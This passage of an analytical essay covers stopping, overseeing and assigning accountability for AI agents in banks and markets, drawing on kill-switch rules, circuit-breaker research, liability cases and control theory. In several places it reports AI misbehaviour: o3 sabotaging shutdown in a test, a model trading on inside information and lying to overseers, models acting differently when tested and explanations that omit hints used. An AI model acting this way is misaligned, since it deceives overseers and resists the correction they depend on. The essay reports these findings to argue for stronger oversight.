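Withdrawing permissions is often the best response to a fault that nobody understands yet. A bank can stop an agent from making payments while staff still use it to read files and draft memos. The bank has to make this change in its payment system, outside the agent's control. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told several models to allow themselves to be shut down, and OpenAI's o3 still sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. That model is now old and the setting was artificial, but putting the control outside the agent is a precaution that takes little effort.

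Fully shutting down an AI system is hard. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, points out that a service spread over several cloud regions may move its traffic away from the disabled part. Copies of a model can restart elsewhere, and outside tools may continue with actions the agent has already started. A bank therefore needs to block payments at the point where they leave the bank, and then deal with any still waiting.

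The technical standards of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, require European trading firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. Firms must be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client each order came from. Compliance staff need either direct access to the kill function or constant contact with someone who has it, and real-time alerts must arrive within five seconds. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $850,000 in that time.

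Cancelling orders would not have been enough at Knight, because the router would have sent new ones. Firms also have to block new orders. The American rule and the MiFID II standards cover only trading, so they don't apply to an agent that pays out loans.

### Authority and rehearsal

Stopping an agent should require less authority than restarting it. An unnecessary stop usually delays a bank's work and annoys a few customers, while restarting too soon can repeat the original loss. One person on duty should therefore be able to pause the agent without knowing what caused the problem. Restarting it should require agreement from two people, at least one of whom does not depend on the agent's output.

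Managers can speed up the decision to stop an agent by writing down the conditions for it beforehand. A bank, for example, might withdraw an agent's access to payments if staff cannot explain an alarm within five minutes, and look for the cause afterwards. Employees also need to know that nobody will punish them for a reasonable false alarm. Junior crew on the aircraft carriers that La Porte and Roberts studied could similarly halt the work.

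Institutions should time detection, decision and halting separately in each drill, because delays at each stage have different remedies. Suppose a bank runs five drills and the total times are 3, 4, 4, 6 and 18 minutes. The average is 7 minutes, but the bank should plan for at least 18, in which time it would lose £180,000 at £10,000 a minute. It should also find out why the slowest drill took so long, for example whether the only person with the right password was unavailable.

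Some drills should take place at night or without the agent's usual supervisor. Staff can practise on a copy of the system first, but eventually they have to test the real switch, with small limits and at a quiet time.

Drills also carry some risk. Knight ran a disaster recovery test one weekend in October 2011, and one of its trading desks was still using the test data to quote prices that Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that problem but did not consider more broadly whether it could prevent wrong orders from other systems. Every drill should end with the removal of the test data, and someone who did not run the drill should confirm that the data is gone.

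### Whether market-wide circuit breakers work

A firm can stop only its own agents, but a market-wide circuit breaker stops everyone's trading when prices have fallen by a set amount. The halt gives people time to check the news, raise money and place orders to buy. But traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it, and so help to trigger it.

China's stock market circuit breaker shows how an automatic trading halt can go wrong. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 share index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index passed both limits on 4 January, the first trading day of the year. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and the fall reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening and acknowledged a "magnet effect", meaning that the limits had drawn prices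 towards them.

This was an imperfect test because investors were also worried about China's currency, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. But the design was still poor. After the first pause, traders knew that another fall of two percentage points would prevent them from trading until the next day.

The US market-wide circuit breaker pauses trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, again at 13%, and closes the market for the day at 20%. It paused trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, and the index did not reach the second limit on any of those days. A working group led by the exchanges concluded that the pauses had calmed trading and found little sign that traders had rushed to trade before they began. However, the exchanges run the breaker and had an interest in a favorable finding, and nobody can observe how the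 same days would have gone without it.

Research on the magnet effect is mixed:

- Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz found that traders speeded up their trades before the New York Stock Exchange's halt of October 1997.
- David Cho and colleagues found that prices in Taiwan accelerated towards the upper daily limit, but had only weak evidence of the same effect near the lower one, which matters more in a crash.
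- Hui Chen and colleagues showed in a mathematical model how a halt can become more likely because a breaker exists. Investors with borrowed money do not want to be stuck with their shares, so they sell earlier.

Some evidence supports halting trading in a single share. Brugler, Linton and colleagues found in a Bank of England working paper that when one share stopped trading, other shares became easier to trade and less volatile. This suggests that a halt can keep trouble from spreading, but it does not show that closing a whole market would have the same benefit.

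AI traders could make the magnet effect stronger, because software can calculate how close the market is to a halt and sell within milliseconds. Danielsson warns that fast AI reactions could interact with circuit breakers and amplify disruption, but doesn't estimate by how much. A short pause is probably safer than a long closure, because traders lose less by waiting through it. The five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash gave traders almost no reason to rush to sell before it.

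### A stop for faulty AI models

At the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). These would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

Breeden raised this as a question for research, not as a proposal. The Bank of England was already working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to simulate what makes trading agents herd. She thought this work could also test two other remedies: making markets more resilient and giving agents objectives that include the public interest. She did not think people could realistically approve every action an agent takes.

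An ordinary circuit breaker already responds to a crash caused by AI, because it is triggered by price movements whatever their cause. A new tool would add something only if it could act earlier, cover several markets at once or stop only the faulty model. To stop only that model, a regulator would have to know which orders came from it. European firms can trace an order to one of their algorithms, but a regulator cannot tell from this whether several firms' algorithms use the same version of one supplier's model.

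Danielsson (2025) had objected to such tools half a year earlier in *AI and financial stability*, arguing that firms cannot simply turn AI off if their systems cannot work without it. A shutdown might cause more disruption than the fault, several firms' systems may be interacting, and an AI might anticipate the shutdown and adapt to it.

Suppose eight of the ten funds with airline shares use the faulty model and a regulator blocks it. The forced selling stops, but lenders can still demand cash that the funds can no longer raise by selling. The funds also cannot buy shares that have become cheap. If they use the same model to check payments for fraud and forecast how much cash they need, they lose those functions too.

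His objection is strong against switching off a model everywhere, but weaker against removing only its permission to place orders. A regulator would still have to decide what happens to margin calls during the stop. The MiFID II standards already require each firm to be able to shut down its trading algorithms without creating disorderly trading. No comparable test exists for many firms stopping at once, and the simulations Breeden described would be a sensible place to try it.

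### Danielsson and Uthemann's alternatives

Danielsson and Uthemann would rather make authorities fast enough to respond. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges arising from artificial intelligence* (2025), they propose that authorities run their own AI, connect it directly to firms' systems and set up crisis lending that starts automatically.

An authority could use its own AI to monitor growing risks and test possible responses. It could keep control of an open model by running it on its own computers, but that model would probably be less capable than a commercial one. Using a foreign supplier might expose confidential data. The London School of Economics' Systemic Risk Centre (2025) estimates that a high-quality private system would cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and suggests that authorities work with domestic suppliers.

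Several authorities could also train one model together through federated learning, in which each trains on its own data and shares only the resulting model weights. Researchers have reconstructed training data from the updates that participants share, so the Systemic Risk Centre seems too confident in its view that individual data are practically impossible to recover from the weights. Authorities would need extra protection, such as adding random noise to the updates.

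The more serious risk is that an authority buys the same model as the firms it supervises. Danielsson points out that the authority would then share the firms' blind spots and might treat everyone's agreement as evidence that nothing is wrong.

Besides running stress scenarios, an authority could use direct links to firms' systems to check compliance, monitor markets continuously and test a rescue before announcing it. These uses depend on the systems answering truthfully. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which a language model traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. Breeden also cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. An authority should therefore compare the systems' answers with what firms do in smaller shocks.

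Asking the questions could also cause trouble. If an authority suddenly asks fifty trading systems how they would react if a certain bank failed, some may treat the question as evidence that the bank is failing. Regular questions about many banks, including healthy ones, would reveal less.

Under automatic crisis lending, a central bank would agree in advance to lend cash or securities as soon as certain market indicators reached set levels. Banks, and perhaps other firms that matter to important markets, could borrow. Danielsson and Uthemann think that relying on people to approve help during a fast crisis could make it worse, because a firm's AI is more likely to start or join a run if it predicts that help won't come in time.

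Their model of investors deciding whether to run shows how this could work. In the example where all investors were AI systems, a crisis occurred if the financial system could not withstand the exit of 30% of them. Suppose it can withstand only 25%. If the central bank commits to lending enough to cover another 10%, the financial system can withstand 35%, and investors who know this have little reason to run. The central bank might then hardly have to lend. The same loans would be much less useful if a committee approved them two days later.

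The promise of emergency loans may also lead firms to take more risk in good times. If lending starts when prices have fallen by 10% and they are already down 9.5%, a firm short of cash could sell a few more shares to trigger the loans. A trigger that uses several indicators, averaged over several minutes, would be harder to manipulate.

Danielsson and Uthemann suggest agreeing on the collateral and haircuts beforehand. A haircut is the difference between what collateral is worth and what the central bank will lend against it. With a 15% haircut, a firm can borrow $85 million against $100 million of bonds, so the central bank is safe unless the bonds lose more than 15% of their value. This limits the central bank's losses but doesn't help it distinguish firms that are short of cash from those that are bankrupt, so an automatic facility would lend to both.

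Automatic lending against collateral would sometimes be unnecessary, as it might have been in 2010, when prices recovered within minutes. Such loans would cost little if they were short-term and well secured. Of the three proposals, this one seems the most practical because it does not need an advanced AI model. It is also the closest to central banks' existing standing loan facilities, although central banks prefer to keep some discretion over help in a crisis.

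### Doing the work by hand

Once an institution has stopped its agents, someone still has to do their work. Breeden asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their main systems quickly from empty computers. She also mentioned Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme as an example of how to let one bank take over another's basic services during a disruption. These options help if computers are lost, but if the AI model is faulty, a separate backup that runs the same model will have the same fault.

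The bakery's bank can go back to writing loan memos by hand, at 30 an hour instead of 90, or 15 if it has halved its team of analysts. It should decide beforehand which memos to write first. If only ten an hour are urgent, such as one for a loan that a business needs to pay its staff on Friday, the smaller team can cope for a day or two while the rest wait. If 25 an hour are urgent, the bank has cut too many analysts or needs an agreement to borrow some.

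This assumes that the analysts still work as well as they used to. Some of the best evidence that they may not comes from medicine. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

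The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a lack of training doesn't explain the fall. But the study was observational, so it supports a real concern about lost skill without proving that AI caused it. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The centres also did more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, counting those with AI) than in the first (795), so tired or hurried doctors could also explain the fall.

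Airline pilots provide a useful comparison because they have relied on automation for much longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

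Loan analysts may follow the same pattern. They will probably remember how to fill in a memo, but may be slower to notice that a bakery's turnover makes no sense for its size. New analysts may never have learned to spot such problems. Danielsson adds that automation can remove the junior jobs in risk and operations where people learn to oversee such systems, which weakens oversight over time.

Regular practice reduces output only modestly. A memo written by hand takes three times as long as one written with AI. If analysts write 5% of their memos by hand, the average time per memo rises by 10%, and the team's output falls from 90 memos an hour to about 82. The bank can plant errors in some of the files used for practice and compare the results from year to year. If analysts catch fewer errors or take much longer, the bank should schedule more practice and lower its estimate of how many loans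 it could handle with the agent switched off.

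## Keeping a named person answerable

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, answer for it and bear consequences. A bank can easily name a manager as accountable for its lending agent, but it is harder to make sure that the manager could have changed what the agent did, especially if the agent makes 1,000 loans a day.

### How speed separates the name from the decision

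If people handled the bakery's loan and it turned out to be a mistake, an investigator could ask each of them what they had known. An agent makes the whole decision in a single run of about a minute, and the head of lending may see only a line in the next morning's report, after the money has been paid out.

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes this as collapsing several decision points into one continuous sequence. The lag is the growing gap between how fast AI expands what an institution does and how fast the institution can govern it. The article attributes it mainly to cost, because another AI decision costs very little, while investigating another disputed decision takes as much of somebody's time as it always did. Institutions often respond by keeping a reviewer's name on every case, even when the reviewer can no longer examine them all.

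The article suggests judging an institution by its "accountability elasticity", the degree to which its capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct grows with its operations. It gives no formula, but a simple one would be

*percentage growth in that capacity* ÷ *percentage growth in decisions*.

At the software company He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers grew by 50% while their total workload grew by 210%, an elasticity of about 0.24.

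An elasticity below 1 is not always a problem. If a faulty update causes 120 wrong refusals, the bank can find the fault once and rerun all 120 cases, so it can correct many more decisions without adding many staff. But it still has to explain the mistake to each customer individually. The article contains no measurements of its own, so the idea is most useful as a planning question. If the bank used its agent a hundred times as much, who would investigate the failures and answer to the people affected?

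### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the person nearest to the failure, even if that person had little control over it. She compared this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the person shields the technology and its makers from much of the criticism.

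One of her examples is Three Mile Island, the accident that Perrow also studied. Early accounts blamed the operators, but a light on their panel showed only that the system had signaled a valve to close, and the valve was stuck open. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had less than four and a half minutes to work out what was happening.

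The person nearest to a failure may deserve some of the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and federal investigators criticised the company's safety culture, but prosecutors did not charge it. Both the driver and the company had a real chance to prevent the crash.

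These cases suggest that people can fairly answer for an automated decision only if they have the authority to change or stop it, the information to recognise that something is wrong, and enough time to act before the harm is done.

Legal sources support much of this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's argument that a responsible party needs knowledge and control at the same moment. Similarly, Mondaq's *The New FCA Non-Financial Misconduct Rules* reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would not expect to hold managers responsible for workplace misconduct that they could not reasonably have known about or had no authority to deal with. The FCA's guidance doesn't mention time, presumably because workplace misconduct seldom takes effect within seconds.

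The FCA also considers what a manager *should* have known, so ignoring obvious warnings is no defence. The same standard should apply to managers responsible for AI. If the named person lacks authority, information or time, the bank has to provide it or hold a more senior person answerable for not providing it.

### Assigning the roles

Suppose that the bakery's bank lets an agent approve and pay out loans of up to £5,000, day and night. It could divide responsibility as follows:

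| Task | Who answers for it | Authority | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the agent's aims | Head of small-business lending | Change the lending rules or withdraw the agent | Losses, complaints and error rates for each kind of business | Monthly, and before any change to the rules |
| Grant its permissions | Head of operational risk | Refuse or remove access to accounts and tools | Everything the agent can reach, and notice of supplier updates | Two working days before an update goes live |
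| Watch it | Duty manager | Pause it or remove its access to payments without asking | Live alarms and the results of sample checks | Payments wait 30 minutes before they leave |
| Shut it down completely | Chief operating officer or a deputy | Stop every copy | The duty manager's report and the plan for manual work | Someone answers the phone within five minutes |

The head of lending should not also grant permissions, because that person's results may look better when the agent lends more. One senior executive should answer for the whole arrangement, including any gaps between the roles. The agent cannot fill any of these roles, even if it resembles the "synthetic employee" in the FSB's abandoned advice.

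The bank also has to match each role to what its holder can do. At 1,000 loans a day, about 21 loans are in the 30-minute delay at any time. A duty manager who needs ten minutes for each file can check three of them before the money leaves, but can pause all 21 at once. The bank can therefore reasonably hold the duty manager answerable for responding to alarms, but not for the quality of every loan.

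Suppose the March update wrongly refuses 120 seaside businesses over two months. That is about two extra refusals a day, and the duty manager's screen shows only the total, normally about 300 a day. The duty manager had authority and time but no useful information, so blaming that person would create a moral crumple zone. The head of lending and the head of operational risk should answer for the error instead. The head of lending could have asked for refusals by type of business, and the head of operational risk could have rerun old cases before the update went live.

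Banks should assign responsibility for overseeing an AI tool before they launch it. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA found some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who would oversee them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise problems or challenge decisions, and the controls the firms added later left gaps in accountability.

### What the log must record

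An investigator may arrive months after the decision, when the supplier has replaced the model and the duty manager has left. In July 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance led by its executive director Sheldon Mills. Reed and colleagues quote its view that regulators and customers need to understand "what an agent did, on what authority, and with what result". To make this possible, the log should contain:

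- the agent's identifier, with the model version, instructions and settings at the time
- copies of the documents and data that it read, because a credit file or web page may change later
- every tool that it used, what it sent and what came back, including attempts that the bank's systems blocked
- messages to and from other agents
- the permission, limit or approval that covered each action, and the name of the person who set it
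- every alarm, what staff could see, what they did and how long they took
- the result, including letters, payments, complaints and later corrections.

All the log entries need times from the same clock, or nobody will be able to tell whether the duty manager acted before or after a payment left. The agent must not be able to edit or delete the entries. Logs full of bank statements are attractive to thieves, so the bank has to restrict who can read them.

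The EU AI Act will require institutions that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. This is short for lending, because a bad loan can take years to default and British customers can generally complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for six years. If each loan decision takes 5 megabytes, six years of the agent's decisions come to about 11 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk, so saving storage space is a poor reason to delete the log early.

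The bank can test its log by asking an employee who had nothing to do with the agent to explain ten old decisions using the log. If the employee has to ask the original staff what happened, the log is incomplete.

### Why the model's explanation is not enough

A language model can produce a convincing reason for refusing the bakery. Reed and colleagues warn that such an explanation has "no necessary connection with the truth", because the model can generate one whether or not it describes what produced the answer.

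In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints in questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their explanations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Newer models may do better, but a bank can't assume that its own model's explanations are complete without testing them.

A controlled comparison is better evidence of why an agent made a decision than the agent's own explanation. Suppose the agent explains that it refused the bakery because turnover was too low, but the investigator suspects that seasonal income was the reason. The investigator can run the saved case 20 times unchanged and 20 times with the same yearly turnover spread evenly over the months. If the agent refuses 18 times with seasonal income and three times with even income, the seasonal pattern mattered, even though the agent didn't mention it.

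AI-written summaries of the log need checking too. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) notes that firms have started using AI to investigate cyberattacks and that early accounts tend to "harden into the record". An error in the first summary can then reach the firm's report to its regulator.

### The Senior Managers regime

Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, British law already makes named individuals in finance responsible for regulated activities and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches (Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI and the future of retail financial* (2026)). Regulators introduced the regime in 2016 in response to problems that the financial crisis had exposed (Bank of England's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026)).

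A breach does not automatically make the manager liable. The regulator must show that the manager was responsible for the activity and did not take the steps it could reasonably expect of someone in that position. In 2023, for example, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. When TSB moved to a new computer system in 2018, many customers lost access to their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB's supplier was ready. A manager who accepts an AI supplier's assurances without checking them could face a similar finding.

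The FCA's guidance of 19 October 2026 applies the regime to AI without adding rules. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to own the risks from the design stage onwards. They don't need to be technical experts, but must understand enough to challenge what they are told. The FCA also warned firms against relying too heavily on a human in the loop. If people often have to prevent bad outcomes, the firm should consider changing the model or using it differently.

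The Mills Review found the regulatory framework sound but under strain, and CMS's *The Mills Review* notes that how "reasonable steps" applies to AI is still an open question. The standard does not require a manager to predict every action, which nobody could do for a language model. The head of lending can still test the agent on old cases, cap its total lending, sample its decisions and act on alarms. Someone who did all this and kept a record would have a good defence even if the agent then failed in a new way, though the bank would still owe its customers a remedy.

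Few cases have tested the standard because most firms still keep people in charge. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out (Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026)). The UK government wants to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability "robust" (*Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*). Approving new managers faster would do little harm to accountability, but vaguer records of who is responsible for what would make it much harder to enforce.

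### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A firm can also be liable to a customer whether or not a regulator penalises one of its managers. The best-known chatbot case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which excluded applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the discount.

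Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity description was his, though Better Markets presents it as the airline's own argument. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

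Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and because Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The decision did not make the airline liable for every mistake, and a company with strong evidence of careful testing might argue that it had met the standard of reasonable care. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information and did not sign a contract or move money.

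Regulators have rejected similar excuses from public bodies. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected frauds. The tax authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate and that it had not understood the model well. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for both.

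These rulings can give firms a reason not to monitor their AI systems closely. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring creates evidence against the firm, while minimal monitoring lets it claim ignorance. A bank that discovers bias in its lending agent may have to answer to its financial regulator, the data protection authority and the courts at once. *Moffatt* shows how a tribunal can reduce this incentive. Air Canada offered no evidence of what the discounted fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that any such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. If courts and regulators treat missing logs in the same way, firms will have much less to gain from keeping no records.

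### When a customer's agent goes too far

The law is less settled when an AI agent acts for the customer. One in five British adults is already open to letting AI make decisions for them, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026).

Suppose a baker tells an AI agent to buy flour and spend no more than £500 on each order. The agent misreads a price and orders £5,000 of flour, the mill delivers it, and the bank pays. The loss could fall on the baker, the mill, the bank or the company that supplied the agent.

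If a human employee had placed the order, a court would ask whether the employee had authority or appeared to have it. But Deborah DeMott, a Duke University law professor quoted by Better Markets, argues that an AI system lacks the capacity to be an agent in the common-law sense. A court would therefore probably treat it as the baker's tool. That would tend to make the baker responsible, but it wouldn't settle what the mill should have noticed.

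Reed and colleagues describe one answer, a model law from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law. It makes the user of an automated system responsible for a contract unless the other party knew, or should have known, that the system was acting in an unintended way. If the bakery normally orders £400 of flour, the mill should perhaps have questioned an order for £5,000, but it had no reason to if the bakery's orders vary between £200 and £6,000. Countries have to adopt the model law before it binds anyone, and it covers the contract but not the bank's payment.

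Under payment law, British banks generally have to refund payments the customer did not authorise, but the baker did authorise the agent, though not for this amount. In the United States, if a customer gives someone access to a household account, that person's transfers usually count as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise. This rule was written for people, and it is unclear whether it covers software.

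It would make sense to place the loss on whoever could most easily have prevented it. If the bank received the £500 limit in a form its software could check and paid anyway, the bank should bear the loss. If the baker never set a limit, the baker should bear more of the loss. If the agent's software ignored a limit the baker had set correctly, the company that supplied the agent should bear the loss, although it will probably try to exclude this liability in its terms of service.

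The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The FCA has not yet said who would bear the loss. Until it does, banks should at least record the limits customers set for their agents, since any later rule will probably depend on them.

### Existing duties or oversight while the system runs

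The Mills Review and the FCA lean towards the view that existing duties are sufficient if regulators and courts enforce them, and Better Markets expects courts to hold companies to something close to strict liability for their agents. Managers who expect to answer for failures have a reason to buy a working stop switch before anything goes wrong.

Reed and colleagues agree that the basic tools still work, but want to change how regulators use them. They would bring suppliers within regulation, because a bank can't manage risks that its supplier has not disclosed. Microsoft, which supplies many of these systems, funded the research, but this proposal would subject it to more regulation. Reed and colleagues would also give overseers access to logs while a system runs and, possibly, authority to suspend it. The AI Act will require users of a high-risk system to suspend it if they have reason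 to think it presents a risk, though not before December 2027.

The proposed standard for AI decisions is weaker. Under it, an AI should perform at least as well as a person in the same situation. This is workable for a single decision, but an agent can match a loan officer's average error rate and still make all its errors on the same day. A regulator should therefore also ask how many decisions could go wrong at the same time.

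Rohde (2026) goes further in *Delegation Without Living Governance*, arguing that rules written beforehand and accountability applied afterwards both fail once machines make judgements faster than people can follow. He cites a 2025 cyberattack in which the attackers chose the targets and approved major steps while AI agents made most of the decisions in between. The case shows how little a formal approval may cover, but it is weaker evidence that the attackers had lost control, because they may well have got what they wanted.

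His argument is strongest where holding someone answerable afterwards cannot repair the harm. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1984 that liability discourages harm less well when those responsible can't pay for it or are unlikely to be sued. Both conditions can apply to systemic risk. A fund that starts a sell-off may be bankrupt by the time anyone sues, and its victims may be unable to prove which of ten funds caused their losses. By contrast, later correction and compensation may be enough for someone wrongly refused a £5,000 loan.

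### Testing the analogy with control theory

Rohde supports his argument with ideas from two founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Norbert Wiener explained that delay weakens feedback. Under Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, as Rohde presents it, a regulator needs at least as much complexity and speed as the system it regulates.

The point about delay is sound. Suppose too many of the agent's loans default, and each month the bank adjusts its lending standard by a fraction *k* of the excess that it measures. Its figures are *d* months old, because loans take time to go bad. In a simple textbook model, the standard settles down only if

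*k* × *d* < π ÷ 2 ≈ 1.57.

Slow oversight can work, but only if the corrections are small. If the figures are 12 months old and the bank corrects 10% of the excess each month, the delay multiplied by the correction rate is 1.2, and the standard settles after some swings. At 20% a month, the product is 2.4. The bank then keeps tightening in response to old loans after it has fixed the problem, later loosens too far, and the swings grow.

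This condition depends on how quickly the harm grows compared with the delay in responding, not on how long the agent spends on each loan. If losses from forced sales double every ten minutes, an overseer who takes an hour to respond will face losses 64 times as large. But if the loan agent's error rate rises from 2% to 6% over six months, careful checks of 200 random files a week should reveal the increase, even though nobody reads most of the decisions. Rohde's conclusion therefore applies much better to the sell-off than to the loans.

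Ashby's law is about variety rather than speed. In a simple form,

*kinds of outcome* ≥ *kinds of fault* ÷ *kinds of response*.

If any one response leads to a different outcome for each fault, an overseer with ten possible responses to 100 kinds of fault cannot reduce the outcomes to fewer than ten kinds. But stopping all payments has the same result for many faults, because no more money leaves, though it stops good payments too. The bank can also reduce the kinds of fault by giving the agent fewer tools.

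Rules written beforehand can therefore work at machine speed if software enforces them. Knight Capital's $2 million limit would have stopped its router in about a second if the firm had connected the two. Rohde accepts that such rules are necessary, but he underestimates how much they can do.

He proposes a "Governance Twin", a separate system that monitors a running AI, detects changes in its behaviour and lets people intervene. The idea comes from his own foundation, and he offers no test of it. His own argument about speed also applies to the twin. If it raises an alarm within a second but a person needs ten minutes to understand it, the harm continues for ten minutes. For fast failures, the twin would need authority to pause the agent without waiting for a person.

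Someone would also have to answer for the twin. If the twin wrongly halts payments and 40 businesses cannot pay their staff, the bank needs to know who set the alarm threshold, who tested it, and who could have released the payments.

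## Keeping decisions legitimate and trusted

If an automatic alarm wrongly halts payments for 40 businesses, a named manager can explain the error and bear the consequences. The owners may still see the decision as illegitimate because they think the bank should never have left it to software, and some may lose trust in the bank and move their accounts elsewhere.

### Legitimacy and trust

Legitimacy is the acceptance, on good grounds, that an institution is entitled to make a decision in the way it does. Good grounds include legal authority, a fair procedure and a real chance of getting mistakes corrected. Trust is the willingness to rely on an institution, with or without good reason.

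Legitimacy and trust can exist without each other. Australians who paid Robodebt demands because they assumed the department had calculated the debts correctly were trusting decisions that had no legal basis. A tenant who loses her case after a fair hearing may accept that the tribunal was entitled to rule against her, but still settle her next dispute privately because the tribunal took 18 months to decide.

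A bank can track customers' trust through surveys, complaints and closed accounts. These measures don't show whether its decisions are legitimate, because customers seldom know how the bank reached them. To judge legitimacy, someone has to check the legal basis for the decisions, the procedure used and what happens to people who object.

### What the waiting time was for

Much of the two weeks the bakery's loan took was waste, but the delay also left time for notice, a hearing, reasons and a second opinion. A bank that decides in a minute has to provide these in some other way.

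| Safeguard | What it gives the customer | Can it come after the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Time to object or prepare | Only if the bank can still undo the action |
| Hearing | A chance to supply facts that the bank lacks | Yes, if waiting for a correction does little harm |
| Reasons | Something specific to challenge | Yes. Software can send them with the decision, but someone must check that they are true |
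| Second opinion | Another person's judgement | Yes, if that person can change the result and does not just ask the same model again |

American courts have ruled for decades on whether a hearing must come before a government decision takes effect. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that New York had to offer people a hearing before it stopped their welfare payments, since someone entitled to the money might have nothing to live on in the meantime. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing later, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need. It weighed the harm to the person, the risk of error, how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government.

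This is close to the bank's rule for prior approval, if the bank also counts the customer's loss. If the bank wrongly refuses a £5,000 loan, it may lose a little interest while the baker loses a summer's trade.

A later hearing also has to come soon enough to be useful. The Court acknowledged in *Mathews* that claimants typically waited more than a year for a final decision. If the baker's offer on an oven expires on Friday, only a hearing before then could save the purchase.

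When people give their views also affects how fair a procedure seems to them. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a target for a task. Some students could give their views beforehand, some only after the researchers had announced the target, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still rated it fairer than those who had no say did. An institution could take this finding as a reason to hold hearings that change nothing, which would win some acceptance without giving people good reason to accept the decision.

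### How people judge automated decisions

Fair procedures matter most to people when a decision goes against them. In 1996 Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 samples from research on layoffs, pay, court cases and other decisions, and found that an unfavourable outcome caused much less resentment when people thought the procedure was fair. Many of the samples came from surveys, so some people may have called the procedure unfair because they disliked the result, but experiments showed the same pattern.

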